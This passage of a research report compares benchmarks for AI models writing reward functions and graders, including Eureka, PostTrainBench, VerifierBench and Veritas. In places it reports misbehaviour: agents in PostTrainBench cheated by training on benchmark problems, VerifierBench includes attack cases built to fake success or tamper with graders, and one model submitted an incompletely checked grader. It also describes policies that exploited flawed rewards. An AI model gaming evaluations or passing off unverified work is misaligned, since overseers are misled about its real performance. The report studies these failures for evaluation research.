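The results also suggest that reading the reward code would have been a poor way to predict which rewards worked. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few correlated negatively but trained much better policies. One reward for the cabinet task had a correlation of −0.30 and a normalised score of almost 12. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, reports similar evidence. It measures the distance between reward functions, which is 0 when two rewards have the same optimal policies.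 A generated reward's distance from the benchmark's own reward had almost no correlation with how well its policy ranked (−0.08 on one suite and +0.08 on another). But the generated rewards were all far closer to the benchmark's than random ones were, so inspection may still catch nonsensical rewards even if it can't rank decent ones.

### How feedback changed one reward function

In another Eureka task, a simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible, and F is its forward speed. The table shows the reward from the second round, what happened to its terms during training, and GPT-4's revision. The variable v is forward speed, h is the height of the torso, and a is the size of the motor commands.

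| | Second round | During training | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | exp(v) | rose from 1.05 to 204.21 | exp(v/5) |
| Posture term | exp(h) | stayed between 3.02 and 3.33 | exp(h/10) |
| Effort term | none | – | −exp(a/5) |
| Fitness | 3.79 | – | 4.37 |

GPT-4 concluded that the posture term had little influence because it barely changed. It rescaled the posture and speed terms and added a penalty for effort. At a speed of 5 and a torso height of 1.2, in the simulator's units, the speed term went from about 45 times as large as the posture term to 2.4 times as large.

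This looks like what a careful engineer would do, but the prompt had already advised GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop a term that stays nearly constant, and to rescale one that is much larger than the rest. Ma and colleagues also trained only one policy per candidate during the search, so part of the rise in fitness may be due to luck.

### Before and after Eureka

In Language to Rewards, an earlier system from 2023, a language model only set the parameters of reward terms that people had defined in advance. A motion planner then acted on those rewards without training a policy. Text2Reward (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) let the model write free-form code, as Eureka does. Policies trained on that code matched or beat those trained on expert-written rewards in 13 of 17 object-handling tasks. Users could also watch a video of the trained robot and comment on it. When the first version was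 decent, two rounds of comments raised success at stacking cubes from zero to nearly 100%. DrEureka (2024) extended Eureka to real robots by adding a safety instruction to the prompt and having the model choose how much to vary the simulator's physics, so that the policy would cope with the real world.

Most later work changes the search for reward functions. *RF-Agent* (2025) explores a tree of them, and *REvolve* (2025) keeps several populations instead of a single winner. *CARD* (2025) avoids some training runs by discarding any candidate that scores stored failures above stored successes. *R^2E* (2026) assigns specialised roles to parallel copies of the model, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses pieces of earlier rewards. *EvoNav* (2026) applies a similar search to robots that navigate through crowds. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) needs no trial and error on new tasks and performs about as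 well as iterative methods on six hand-manipulation tasks.

Many of these refinements may add little. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods on 21 tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Each method could train 40 policies per search, except CARD, which trains far fewer. REvolve did best overall, and the others were hard to tell apart. In a separate test of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback for the model and selecting candidates by task success. The benefit of selecting by task success suggests that good results depend heavily on a good F.

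A more basic problem for someone choosing a model to write graders is that this literature compares search procedures and rarely compares models. *MLREF* also used a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for all its calls. Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and got worse results, though still at or above human level on most tasks in the first suite. But that compares only two models, both from 2023, and this literature has nothing like the SWT-Bench leaderboard. So even if outcome scoring is the right method, Eureka-style studies provide almost no scores for predicting how well a model will build graders.

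### Who decides what counts as success?

In every Eureka task, people supplied F. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka can refine a reward but can't define good performance.

It matters even more for the analogy with post-training, because for many language-model tasks F corresponds to the pass-or-fail grader, and developers usually train on that grader directly. They deal with rare rewards by choosing tasks that the policy already solves at least 2 to 3% of the time, so they have less need for shaping. Eureka therefore starts with the equivalent of the grader that a builder would have to write, and it generates shaped rewards that the builder often doesn't need. Its results mainly measure skill at shaping rewards towards a known success measure.

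The success measure can also be wrong. One of the 29 tasks is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The paper's appendix defines F as 1 if the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, and the formula doesn't include the water. Starting from the human-written reward, Eureka raised the success rate on this task from 0.11 to 0.91. But a policy that held the spout beside the bucket and poured nothing would also count as a success. In this report's terms, that is a false acceptance, and scoring by outcome can't reveal it because the mistake is in the outcome measure.

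*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents the same problem in trained policies. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written script earned a similar reward by making the humanoid hop while facing backwards. In a care task, a robot that had learned to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The only raters were two of the paper's authors, but these cases require little fine judgement.

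Ma and colleagues tried working without F. A person watched the humanoid after each round and described the fault in ordinary language, and GPT-4 wrote one new reward in response. The first policy moved in forward squat jumps, the second waddled with its torso low, and the third hopped on one foot. GPT-4's fourth reward dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it. Most of the 20 people who later compared videos preferred the resulting gait to that of the best ordinary Eureka policy, although it was somewhat slower and had lower fitness.

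This variant is much closer to grader engineering, where the builder reads attempts and repairs the reward, but it relied on the person to notice every fault. RDA (2026) gives that job to a vision-language model, which splits the instruction into subtasks and rates frames from a video of the policy. ERA-U, an improved version from the *Bird's-Eye View* team, outperformed most methods that do use F, though the team had used benchmark scores on four tasks to choose its design. RDA was less consistent where success is hard to see. In the care tasks, where a video may not show how hard a robot is pressing, even the human raters' judgements of completion correlated only weakly with the benchmark score (0.36, compared with 0.78 on simpler object-handling tasks).

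Wan and colleagues propose a way to check a training gain when nobody has a trusted F. Score the first and last versions of the policy with the grader used in training, then score both again with a panel of graders that the policy never trained against:

share of the gain that transfers = gain according to the panel ÷ gain according to the training grader

If a policy's score rises from 0.40 to 0.80 on the training grader but from 0.40 to 0.50 on the panel, only a quarter of the gain transfers. This method depends on the panel making different mistakes from the training grader. If all the graders used the same wrong formula, like the matching bugs in the K2 Team's science tasks, a false gain would look real. Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark in robotics that tests how easily policies can exploit a grader.

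### What a training run costs

Simulation makes outcome scoring practical. A Eureka search of up to 80 candidates took less than a day on one machine with eight A100 graphics processors. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that thousands of policy updates follow each call to the language model, so outcome scoring is still the compute-intensive part of the method.

The same procedure would be far more expensive for language models. If each candidate grader needed the $2,400 of computing that Mechanize estimates for a typical training task, trying 400 graders for one task would cost $960,000. Developers also train on many tasks at once, so the final model's score doesn't show which grader helped. They could test graders in small runs on small models, but the ranking might not hold for a stronger policy. *Bird's-Eye View* deliberately used a modest learning algorithm for some of its tasks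 because a stronger one would have solved several of them under almost any reasonable reward. A reward's measured quality therefore depends partly on the learner.

Supporters of the second view can fairly reply that iterating on feedback from training is part of grader engineering. Auriel W reads trajectories to find broken environments, and the K2 Team uses repeated attempts to find ambiguous instructions. Test writers in SWT-Bench never see how a policy responds to their tests. Eureka does give GPT-4 feedback from training, and performance fell by 28.6% without detailed feedback, which shows that GPT-4 used it.

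Newer evidence weakens this reply. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* split a fixed budget of 16 candidates into anything from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. On seven of ten tasks, the split made no clear difference. More rounds helped on the other three, where the robot had to open a drawer, insert a peg, or pick up and place an object. Later rounds also tended to change the weights of existing terms more than the structure of the reward. So these studies test skill at revising a reward mainly on the harder tasks. The feedback is also much tidier than in post-training, where a builder may have to search long transcripts for the fault rather than read a few lists of numbers.

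### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) applies outcome scoring to language models. An agent receives a base model (one that has had only pre-training), a target benchmark, one H100 GPU and ten hours. It has internet access but no starter code or training data, and it can use any training method. Its score is the trained model's result on the benchmark's test set. The four base models have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and the seven benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, function calling, creative writing and health advice. Agents may not train on test data or submit a different model. A language model checks for violations, and any run it flags gets the untrained base model's score.

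In the March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 led with a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% without training, or 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt, and their developers' post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's post-trained version. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

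The agents wrote hardly any reward functions. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and needs no grader. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always GRPO after a first stage of fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Their reward functions only extracted the final answer and checked whether it was correct. Writing such a grader exercises almost none of the six skills, because the benchmark's format already determines what counts as correct.

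The scores don't show whether even these simple graders helped. Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning the most but averaged only 16.4%. It scored 42.4% on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, which was the best result of any agent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 25.7%, well below the 45.0% that the base models achieved with examples in the prompt. Rank and colleagues ran it only once per combination of base model and benchmark, and its choice of data could explain either result.

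Other skills affect the score too, including finding data, setting the training parameters and managing the ten hours. The harness also matters. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could get from 7.5% to around 30% just by teaching the base models to follow instructions and format their answers. Every agent they tested scored below 30%, so none needed a good grader to reach its score.

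Some agents also raised their scores by cheating. In an extended evaluation, the language model that checks for violations flagged 23 cases, 12 of them among Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Most involved training on benchmark problems or close copies. How far an outcome score can be trusted therefore depends on the checks on how the agent achieved it. Isolating grader skill would also require holding the base model, training tasks and algorithm constant and letting the agent change only the grader.

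## Third view: grader writing has to be tested directly

When a grader's score depends on a training run, as in PostTrainBench, many skills besides grader writing affect the result. A simpler benchmark isolates grader writing by leaving out the training. A model writes a grader for a task, and the evaluators run it on many attempts they already know to be right or wrong. On the third view, only this kind of benchmark measures the skill, and only if the attempts are varied enough.

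The argument is that a solver needs only one valid solution, but a grader has to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one, including attempts designed to fool it. The grader's writer must therefore separate what the task requires from what it leaves open. A direct test of this skill needs several right programs and several wrong ones. SWT-Bench's fail-to-pass check uses one of each, and TestGenEval's mutation score adds only more wrong ones.

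### How VerifierBench builds its hidden cases

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks for AI agents. In 95 "tool-call" tasks, the grader checks which functions an agent called and with which arguments. In 80 "state" tasks, it checks the agent's actions in a simulated environment, such as a shop or a bank, and the resulting state. In 47 "code" tasks, it checks a repair to a real Python project. The model that writes the grader gets the instruction and environment that a solver would get, plus a description of the grader's inputs and outputs. It has up to 90 minutes per task and is not given a reference solution. The finished graders then judge 4,993 hidden cases in total.

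| Group | Correct verdict | Cases | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | pass | 222 | one known solution per task |
| Valid variants | pass | 1,344 | 840 cosmetic changes and 504 alternative implementations or routes |
| Ordinary errors | fail | 2,629 | unfinished work, partial solutions, near misses, new side effects |
| Attacks | fail | 798 | attempts that exploit gaps in the checks, fake a success signal or interfere with the grader |

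These labels could themselves be wrong, so the team audited the cases together with the graders that came with the original benchmarks. The audit has six checks:

1. Run the original grader on every case and compare its verdict with the intended label.
2. Run it again from the same starting state and confirm that the verdict stays the same.
3. Link every recorded verdict to the exact case and grader version that produced it.
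4. Confirm that no two cases in a task look identical to a grader but carry opposite labels.
5. Confirm that the cases expose three trivial graders, which accept everything, reject everything, or accept only the reference solution.
6. Alter one check in the original grader at a time and confirm that at least one case then gets a different verdict.

When a label and a verdict disagreed in the first check, the team used the task's requirements to decide which was wrong. It dropped 45 of the initial 267 tasks because of defects in the original materials, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 35 of those 37, the program that reads the test output counted skipped tests as passes.

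### Why a grader that rejects everything scores zero

Yin and colleagues compute the grader's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) on each task, in percent, and average each over all tasks. The headline score is normalised balanced accuracy:

score = TPR + TNR − 100

Perfect agreement scores 100. A grader that rejects everything has a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 100, so it scores 0. Plain accuracy would give that grader 68.6%, the share of invalid cases in the benchmark. A grader that accepts everything also scores 0. A crash or a missing verdict counts as an error, so a model that never delivered a working grader would score −100.

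Yin and colleagues compare three models on one task of each type. The table shows how many valid cases each grader accepted, how many invalid ones it rejected, and the score over these three tasks alone.

| Task (valid cases, invalid cases) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update a user profile (6, 18) | 0, 18 | 6, 6 | 6, 16 |
| Change an order's address (9, 8) | 0, 8 | 9, 8 | 9, 8 |
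| Parse a date in web traffic (4, 11) | 4, 11 | 4, 11 | 3, 6 |
| TPR | 33.3 | 100 | 91.7 |
| TNR | 100 | 77.8 | 81.1 |
| Score | 33.3 | 77.8 | 72.8 |

Sol's first two graders rejected every attempt because they tried and failed to read plain text as structured data. Sol's plain accuracy over the three tasks would still be 73%, close to Opus 4.8's 79%. The Opus grader for the profile task, by contrast, accepted 12 wrong attempts because it checked that the location had changed but barely checked that the name and email had stayed the same. Kimi K3's grader for the last task timed out on six cases.

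The score divided by 100 equals the true positive rate minus the false acceptance rate, as long as every case gets a verdict. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, that difference determines whether training helps or harms. But VerifierBench averages this difference over many graders, and a middling average can come from a mix of excellent and useless ones.

### Valid solutions are the weak point

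In the main comparison, 19 models wrote graders in the same harness, Pi, and scored between 10.6 and 62.1. Each model rejected invalid cases more reliably than it accepted valid ones, with true negative rates of 79.2% to 96.3% and true positive rates of 21.1% to 70.2%. The table below shows seven of the models, with their scores on each type of task in the last three columns.

| Model | Score | TPR | TNR | Attacks accepted | Tool-call | State | Code |
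|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1 | 67.4 | 94.6 | 7.4% | 83.0 | 29.1 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.0 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 13.5% | 68.0 | 34.6 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 13.4% | 72.8 | 16.5 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9 | 56.8 | 96.0 | 0.8% | 85.2 | 16.1 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.8 | 65.5 | 79.2 | 10.1% | 71.0 | 0.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.2 | 57.6 | 82.6 | 13.6% | 57.5 | 30.7 | 21.4 |
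| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 10.6 | 21.1 | 89.5 | 3.7% | 26.9 | 0.8 | −5.6 |

Results varied widely by task type. Averaged over the 19 models, graders accepted 79.2% of valid cases on tool-call tasks, 40.2% on code tasks and 27.7% on state tasks. Model rankings also changed: Kimi K2.6 ranked third on tool-call tasks and seventeenth on state tasks, while Qwen3.7 Plus ranked fourteenth on tool-call tasks and second on state tasks.

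A low rate of accepted attacks is hard to interpret on its own, because a grader that accepts almost nothing also accepts few attacks. On code tasks, graders written by 17 of the 19 models accepted no attacks, though those models' scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9. Attacks succeeded mostly on tool-call tasks, where Opus 4.8's graders accepted 31.1% of them. The attacks are also fixed in advance, so they don't target gaps in the particular grader under test, whereas a policy in training would.

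GPT-6 Astra's graders rejected or failed to judge 31% of the reference solutions and 43% of the alternative implementations, so false rejections aren't limited to unusual solutions. Most come from a few graders that fail completely. For the nine models with detailed records, Yin and colleagues found that 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from graders that rejected every case in their task.

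Quality varied widely in a separate batch of 222 graders that GPT-6 Astra wrote in Pi at low reasoning effort. The batch scored 59.0, but 75 of the graders rejected everything and scored zero, so the other 147 must have averaged about 89. A developer with one correct solution per task could catch all 75 by running that solution. The Qwen team's pipeline for pull requests and the K2 Team's task factory already include such a check. VerifierBench therefore measures a harder job than much current grader building, because nobody has solved its tasks yet. Its scores probably understate how useful a model would be on tasks that come with a sound reference solution.

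The harness affects the results almost as much as the model. Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Claude Code, the best result of all 36 combinations. All five models that ran in OpenAI's Codex scored lower there, with Sol falling from 52.9 to 26.2. Other settings also differed in these comparisons. Opus had its reasoning mode on in Claude Code, but the mode was off in the Pi records that show the setting.

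Yin and colleagues found that changing only GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort made little difference to its score. High effort raised the score by 0.5 in Pi and lowered it by 1.3 in Claude Code. It helped on code tasks and hurt on state tasks, perhaps because the model used up its 20 allowed runs in the environment. In Pi, the model hit that limit on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks at high effort, up from 4. On 30 of the 32 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, it hit the limit before writing the first version of the grader.

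The VerifierBench scores are probably already behind the frontier. They don't cover Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GLM 5.3 or Grok 4.6, all of which were on a coding leaderboard that Ruby on Rails (2026) published in August. Leaving out Opus 5 also removes the most interesting comparison with test writing, because that model leads on TestSuiteBench.

### A lookup missing from the allowlist

In one of the simulated bank tasks, an agent must submit a credit-card application for a customer and record why another account was closed. The agent may look up the customer's past disputes, which changes nothing in the database. GPT-6 Astra, running in Claude Code at low effort, wrote a grader whose list of permitted tools omitted this lookup. The grader treated the lookup as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine valid attempts without running any of them.

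The model had tested its grader with a sample solution it wrote, but that solution didn't use the dispute lookup, so the test would not have revealed the mistake even if it had succeeded. The test failed because the model had used up its 20 runs and the grader could no longer replay the solution. The model acknowledged in its final message that it had not finished checking a valid solution, but submitted the grader anyway.

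Yin and colleagues examined 16 such graders by the same model and found each of the two failures in eight of them. In the first eight, no valid solution ever passed during development. In the other eight, the tests passed but used only solutions that the mistaken rule happened to allow, which Yin and colleagues call "confirmatory self-testing". One of these graders, for a bug in the web framework Django, rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`. The model's own test patch edited a different file and passed, but all four valid hidden patches edited an `__init__.py`. Another grader by the same model, without this rule, accepted all four and still rejected all ten wrong patches. The team chose the 16 graders to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

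Testing more solutions of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the rule. For each condition, the model needed to check whether the task actually imposed it, then test a solution that varied only that property. This is close to the skill of accepting solutions the builder did not foresee.

### Veritas and the effect of the harness

If the quality of a grader depends so much on the harness, a better harness should produce better graders from the same model. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a harness for writing graders by adding three mechanisms to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

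The "evidence header" lists the evidence the grader will have when it runs and instructs the model to base every check on it. If the final state of a database can settle a question, it overrides the transcript, since an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without doing so. In one bank task, a plain OpenCode grader accepted a run with no recorded identity check because the customer had mentioned a date of birth in the chat. The Veritas grader looked for the database record and rejected the run.

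A library of 19,603 domain rules covers obligations that a task doesn't state. Most of the rules are for finance and law, with smaller sets for banking and airlines. The model searches the library like a folder of files and applies only the relevant rules. When Claude Code wrote a grader for a flight booking without the library, it assumed a basic-economy ticket included no free bag and rejected a correct booking. With Veritas's mechanisms added, it found a rule that ties the baggage allowance to membership status and accepted the booking.

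The model is given nine principles for writing graders, which cover what to judge, how loosely to compare and how to make sure it delivers a working file. For example, a grader must fail an attempt that only looks finished. In one science task, the goal is to write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, and the environment contains a placeholder that always answers with the centre of the plate. A plain OpenCode grader checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The Veritas grader created artificial damage at three known points and required an answer within 3 cm of each, so the placeholder failed because it was 5.7 cm off.

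Zhang and colleagues measure agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a quarter of the attempts are correct, a grader that rejects everything agrees with 75% of the labels. Chance agreement for that grader is also 75%, so its κ is 0. The team's version, κ*, counts a missing verdict as wrong. The model was GLM-5.2 throughout.

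| Benchmark | Worst plain harness | Plain OpenCode | Best plain harness | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.164 | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.396 | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | −0.043 | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science | −0.201 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas leads on all four benchmarks, but its margins over the best plain harness are small. On τ²-bench, two runs of plain Claude Code differed by 0.083, which is more than Veritas's lead of 0.061. The team also developed Veritas's mechanisms on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table, so the two terminal benchmarks are the fairer test. The gap between the worst and best plain harnesses is far too large to be noise, so a grader-writing score reflects the combination of model and harness. Veritas's advantage was less consistent with other models. It beat the vendor's own harness for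 Qwen3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lost to Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol.

On τ²-bench, removing only the authoring principles lowered κ* from 0.787 to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode. The model still had the evidence list and the rules, and it used them to write more checks, which rejected more correct attempts. Removing only the rules lowered κ* to 0.472, and removing only the evidence header lowered it to 0.726.

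A low κ* can mean that a grader judged badly or that there was no grader. On Terminal-Bench, Pi's graders had the highest agreement with the official verdicts when they gave one (κ = 0.671), but 67 of the 189 attempts got no verdict, which reduced κ* to 0.048. Veritas left only seven attempts without a verdict, but it accepted just 45% of the reference solutions while rejecting 97% of the attempts that did nothing. Its errors were therefore mostly rejections of correct work, as they were on VerifierBench. This confirmation is only partly independent because the two papers share three authors.

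### How good are the graders that people write?

Neither team had people write graders under the same conditions. The nearest thing to a human baseline is the quality of the graders in published benchmarks, and many of those graders are poor.

SWE-bench has the longest record. Its graders are the tests that developers wrote for their own fixes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that the screening flagged 61.1% of these for tests that could reject valid solutions, and that 68.3% were removed overall. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

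In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that 26 of those 500 tasks still had tests that were too weak. They had GPT-4o write additional tests, ran them on patches that had already passed, and examined by hand every patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, concerned missing values in two columns of data. The original test removed values from both columns in the same rows, so it passed a patch that crashed when only one column had missing values. Across SWE-bench Verified and a second subset called Lite, the new tests and a corrected log reader exposed 345 wrong patches that had counted as correct. About a quarter of the rankings on the Verified leaderboard changed.

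OpenAI has since stopped using both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it had recommended. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites contamination, meaning that models may have seen the tasks in training. The company also audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. It found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, according to Useful Machines, a website that summarised the audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

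Zhang and colleagues audited the official graders of six benchmarks and counted a defect only if they could demonstrate it by running a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept a near miss; on 24 more, the database check passes an agent that did nothing |
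| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to a fix with a piece missing |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a defective output |
| TB-Science | 70 | 3 accept a defective output |

In Agents' Last Exam, one grader for a medical survival analysis searched the script for five text patterns and passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. Of the 158 suspected defects in that benchmark that a second model tried and failed to refute, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Zhang and colleagues conclude that official graders mostly err towards leniency and generated graders towards strictness.

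The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but the first half depends partly on which cases the auditors examined. Yu and colleagues examined patches that had passed, so they could find only graders that were too lenient. The counterexamples for DeepSWE were all incomplete fixes, which also can reveal only leniency. OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where overly strict graders are bound to be common. The 2024 screening covered tasks whether or not models had solved them, and it found that the tests for most of them were too strict. So for graders made from pull requests, human-written tests may be too strict at least as often as they are too lenient.

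These audits make the models' scores look less bad. A model that writes a useless grader for a third of its tasks is unreliable, but professional developers needed several rounds of review to get SWE-bench to its present state. The comparison is limited, because developers wrote the SWE-bench tests to protect their own projects, not to judge every possible fix.

### Similar results from specifications and code checkers

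Two benchmarks by separate teams test skills close to grader writing. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write executable specifications, which are Python functions that check a program's inputs and outputs. A specification passes only if it accepts all the valid behaviour and rejects all the invalid behaviour in its test set. The best model wrote passing specifications for 47.0% of 2,494 self-contained programming problems. On 500 issues from real repositories, the highest pass rate was 20.2%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

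Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications were too loose on the self-contained problems and too strict in real repositories. They accepted all valid behaviour on 88.1% of the self-contained problems but rejected all invalid behaviour on only 52.8%. In real repositories, the figures were 30.8% and 53.0%. The scoring contributes to the strictness, since a repository specification is checked against more than 120 test runs on average and one wrong rejection fails it. Still, the pattern suggests that models write overly strict checks in complex environments rather than everywhere.

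Chen and colleagues also compared writing a specification with solving the same kind of task. GPT-5 solved 72.8% of the repository issues but specified only 10.2% correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer (63.8%) and specified more (18.4%). This matches TestSuiteBench's finding that repair scores poorly predict checking skill.

*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the writing of static-analysis checkers, which are programs that find a type of security flaw by reading code without running it. Each of the 300 tasks supplies a vulnerable and a repaired version of a project. Averaged over 21 combinations of model and harness, 73.65% of the checkers could tell the two versions apart, but only 32.30% passed the complete evaluation, which also covers false alarms in other code and the quality of the checker's logic. Fail-to-pass scoring uses only the two versions, so it would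 have produced the higher figure.

The gap overstates how many checkers were bad. A quarter of the failures that He and colleagues analysed came from running out of time, and another 23% came from a language model's low rating of the agent's working process. Excess false alarms caused 16%. As on VerifierBench, changing the harness could change the models' ranking. Opus 4.8 led in two harnesses and DeepSeek V4 Pro led in the third.

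### Do test-writing scores predict grader-writing scores?

Nobody seems to have published a correlation between scores on test-writing or reward-writing benchmarks and skill at building graders. The table below is an original comparison of published scores for models that appear on VerifierBench and at least one related benchmark. The TestSuiteBench column gives the share of planted bugs that a model's tests detect, and the CheckerBench column gives the mean score over three harnesses.

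| Model | VerifierBench, all tasks | VerifierBench, code tasks | TestSuiteBench | CheckerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1 | 75.8 | 50.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | – | 38.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.4 | 76.9 | – | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9 | 50.1 | 37.7 | 29.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.8 | 58.1 | – | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.8 | 66.8 | – | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.5 | 53.9 | 28.6 | – |

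The three models with TestSuiteBench scores rank in the same order on VerifierBench overall. This supports the first view only very weakly, because three models would land in the same order by chance one time in six. On the code tasks, where the rankings should agree most, DeepSeek V4 Flash moves ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the five models with CheckerBench scores, the rank correlation between CheckerBench and VerifierBench is 0.4 overall and 0.5 on the code tasks. With five models, only a perfect match would be statistically significant. The benchmarks also use different harnesses and reasoning settings, which can change a model's score by more than the gaps between models in the table.

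SWT-Bench itself has even fewer results to compare. In spring 2026, Michelini and Neubig found Claude far ahead in the SWT-Bench category of their index, but Opus 4.8 came only fourth on VerifierBench's code tasks. The index predates Opus 4.8, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Correlations within VerifierBench are more informative because they cover all 19 models. The rank correlation, calculated from the published rankings, is 0.68 between tool-call and code tasks, 0.37 between code and state tasks, and 0.15 between tool-call and state tasks. Only the first is statistically significant. Skill at writing graders for code therefore seems to be a weak predictor of skill at writing graders for a simulated bank, even when the harness and scoring are the same. Scores on state tasks are low and noisy, which weakens any correlation. But if grader-writing scores on code don't predict the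 state results, test-writing scores, which come entirely from code, are unlikely to predict them better.

### Borrowed labels, constructed attempts and no training

The direct benchmarks also have weaknesses. Their labels come from existing graders, and the audits above show how often those are wrong. Yin and colleagues removed the faulty ones they could find, but a label and an original grader can agree because both contain the same mistake. A generated grader would then lose points for correctly enforcing a requirement the original had missed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in Veritas.

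The attempts are also mostly artificial. More than half of VerifierBench's valid cases are cosmetic variations, and many of Veritas's invalid ones are reference solutions with a line or a number changed. Real attempts by a strong policy may contain subtler errors or be correct in more unusual ways. VerifierBench is therefore better for detecting graders that fail badly than for ranking those that work. Its rankings also come from a single generation per model and task, without significance tests.

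The tasks don't test some of the six skills at all. The model writes each grader once and never revises it after seeing real attempts, and no task requires judging open-ended work such as a contract.

Most importantly, nobody has trained a policy on the graders from either benchmark. VerifierBench's score rightly gives no credit to a grader that rejects everything, but it penalizes a percentage point of false rejection as much as a point of false acceptance. Only experiments can show whether the two do equal harm in training. Zhang and colleagues leave testing whether better agreement leads to better self-improvement to future work.

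## Do better tests train better coding models?

VerifierBench and Veritas lack training experiments, but several teams have run them for test suites. They had language models write tests for programming problems, measured how well the tests separated right programs from wrong ones, and then trained models with those tests. The first view depends on these experiments, because if suites that separate programs better don't train better models, a high score on SWT-Bench or TestGenEval is weak evidence of skill at building graders, even for code.

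Most of the experiments use competition programming, where a program reads an input, prints an output and has to finish within a time limit.

### How HardTestGen catches slow programs

Many wrong programs in this field compute the right answer too slowly. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path edge by edge, so its running time grows with the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Randomly generated trees are shallow, so the program passes random tests. It runs out of time only on a large tree that forms one long chain.

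HardTestGen starts from a problem statement and correct programs that people have submitted. GPT-4o then writes:

- ten small inputs;
- a program that generates random valid inputs, or one program for each kind of answer (such as "Yes" and "No");
- descriptions of flawed solutions, with programs that generate inputs on which those solutions would fail or time out;
- a validator that rejects inputs that break the problem's rules;
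- a comparison function for problems with several acceptable outputs (25.4% of the dataset).

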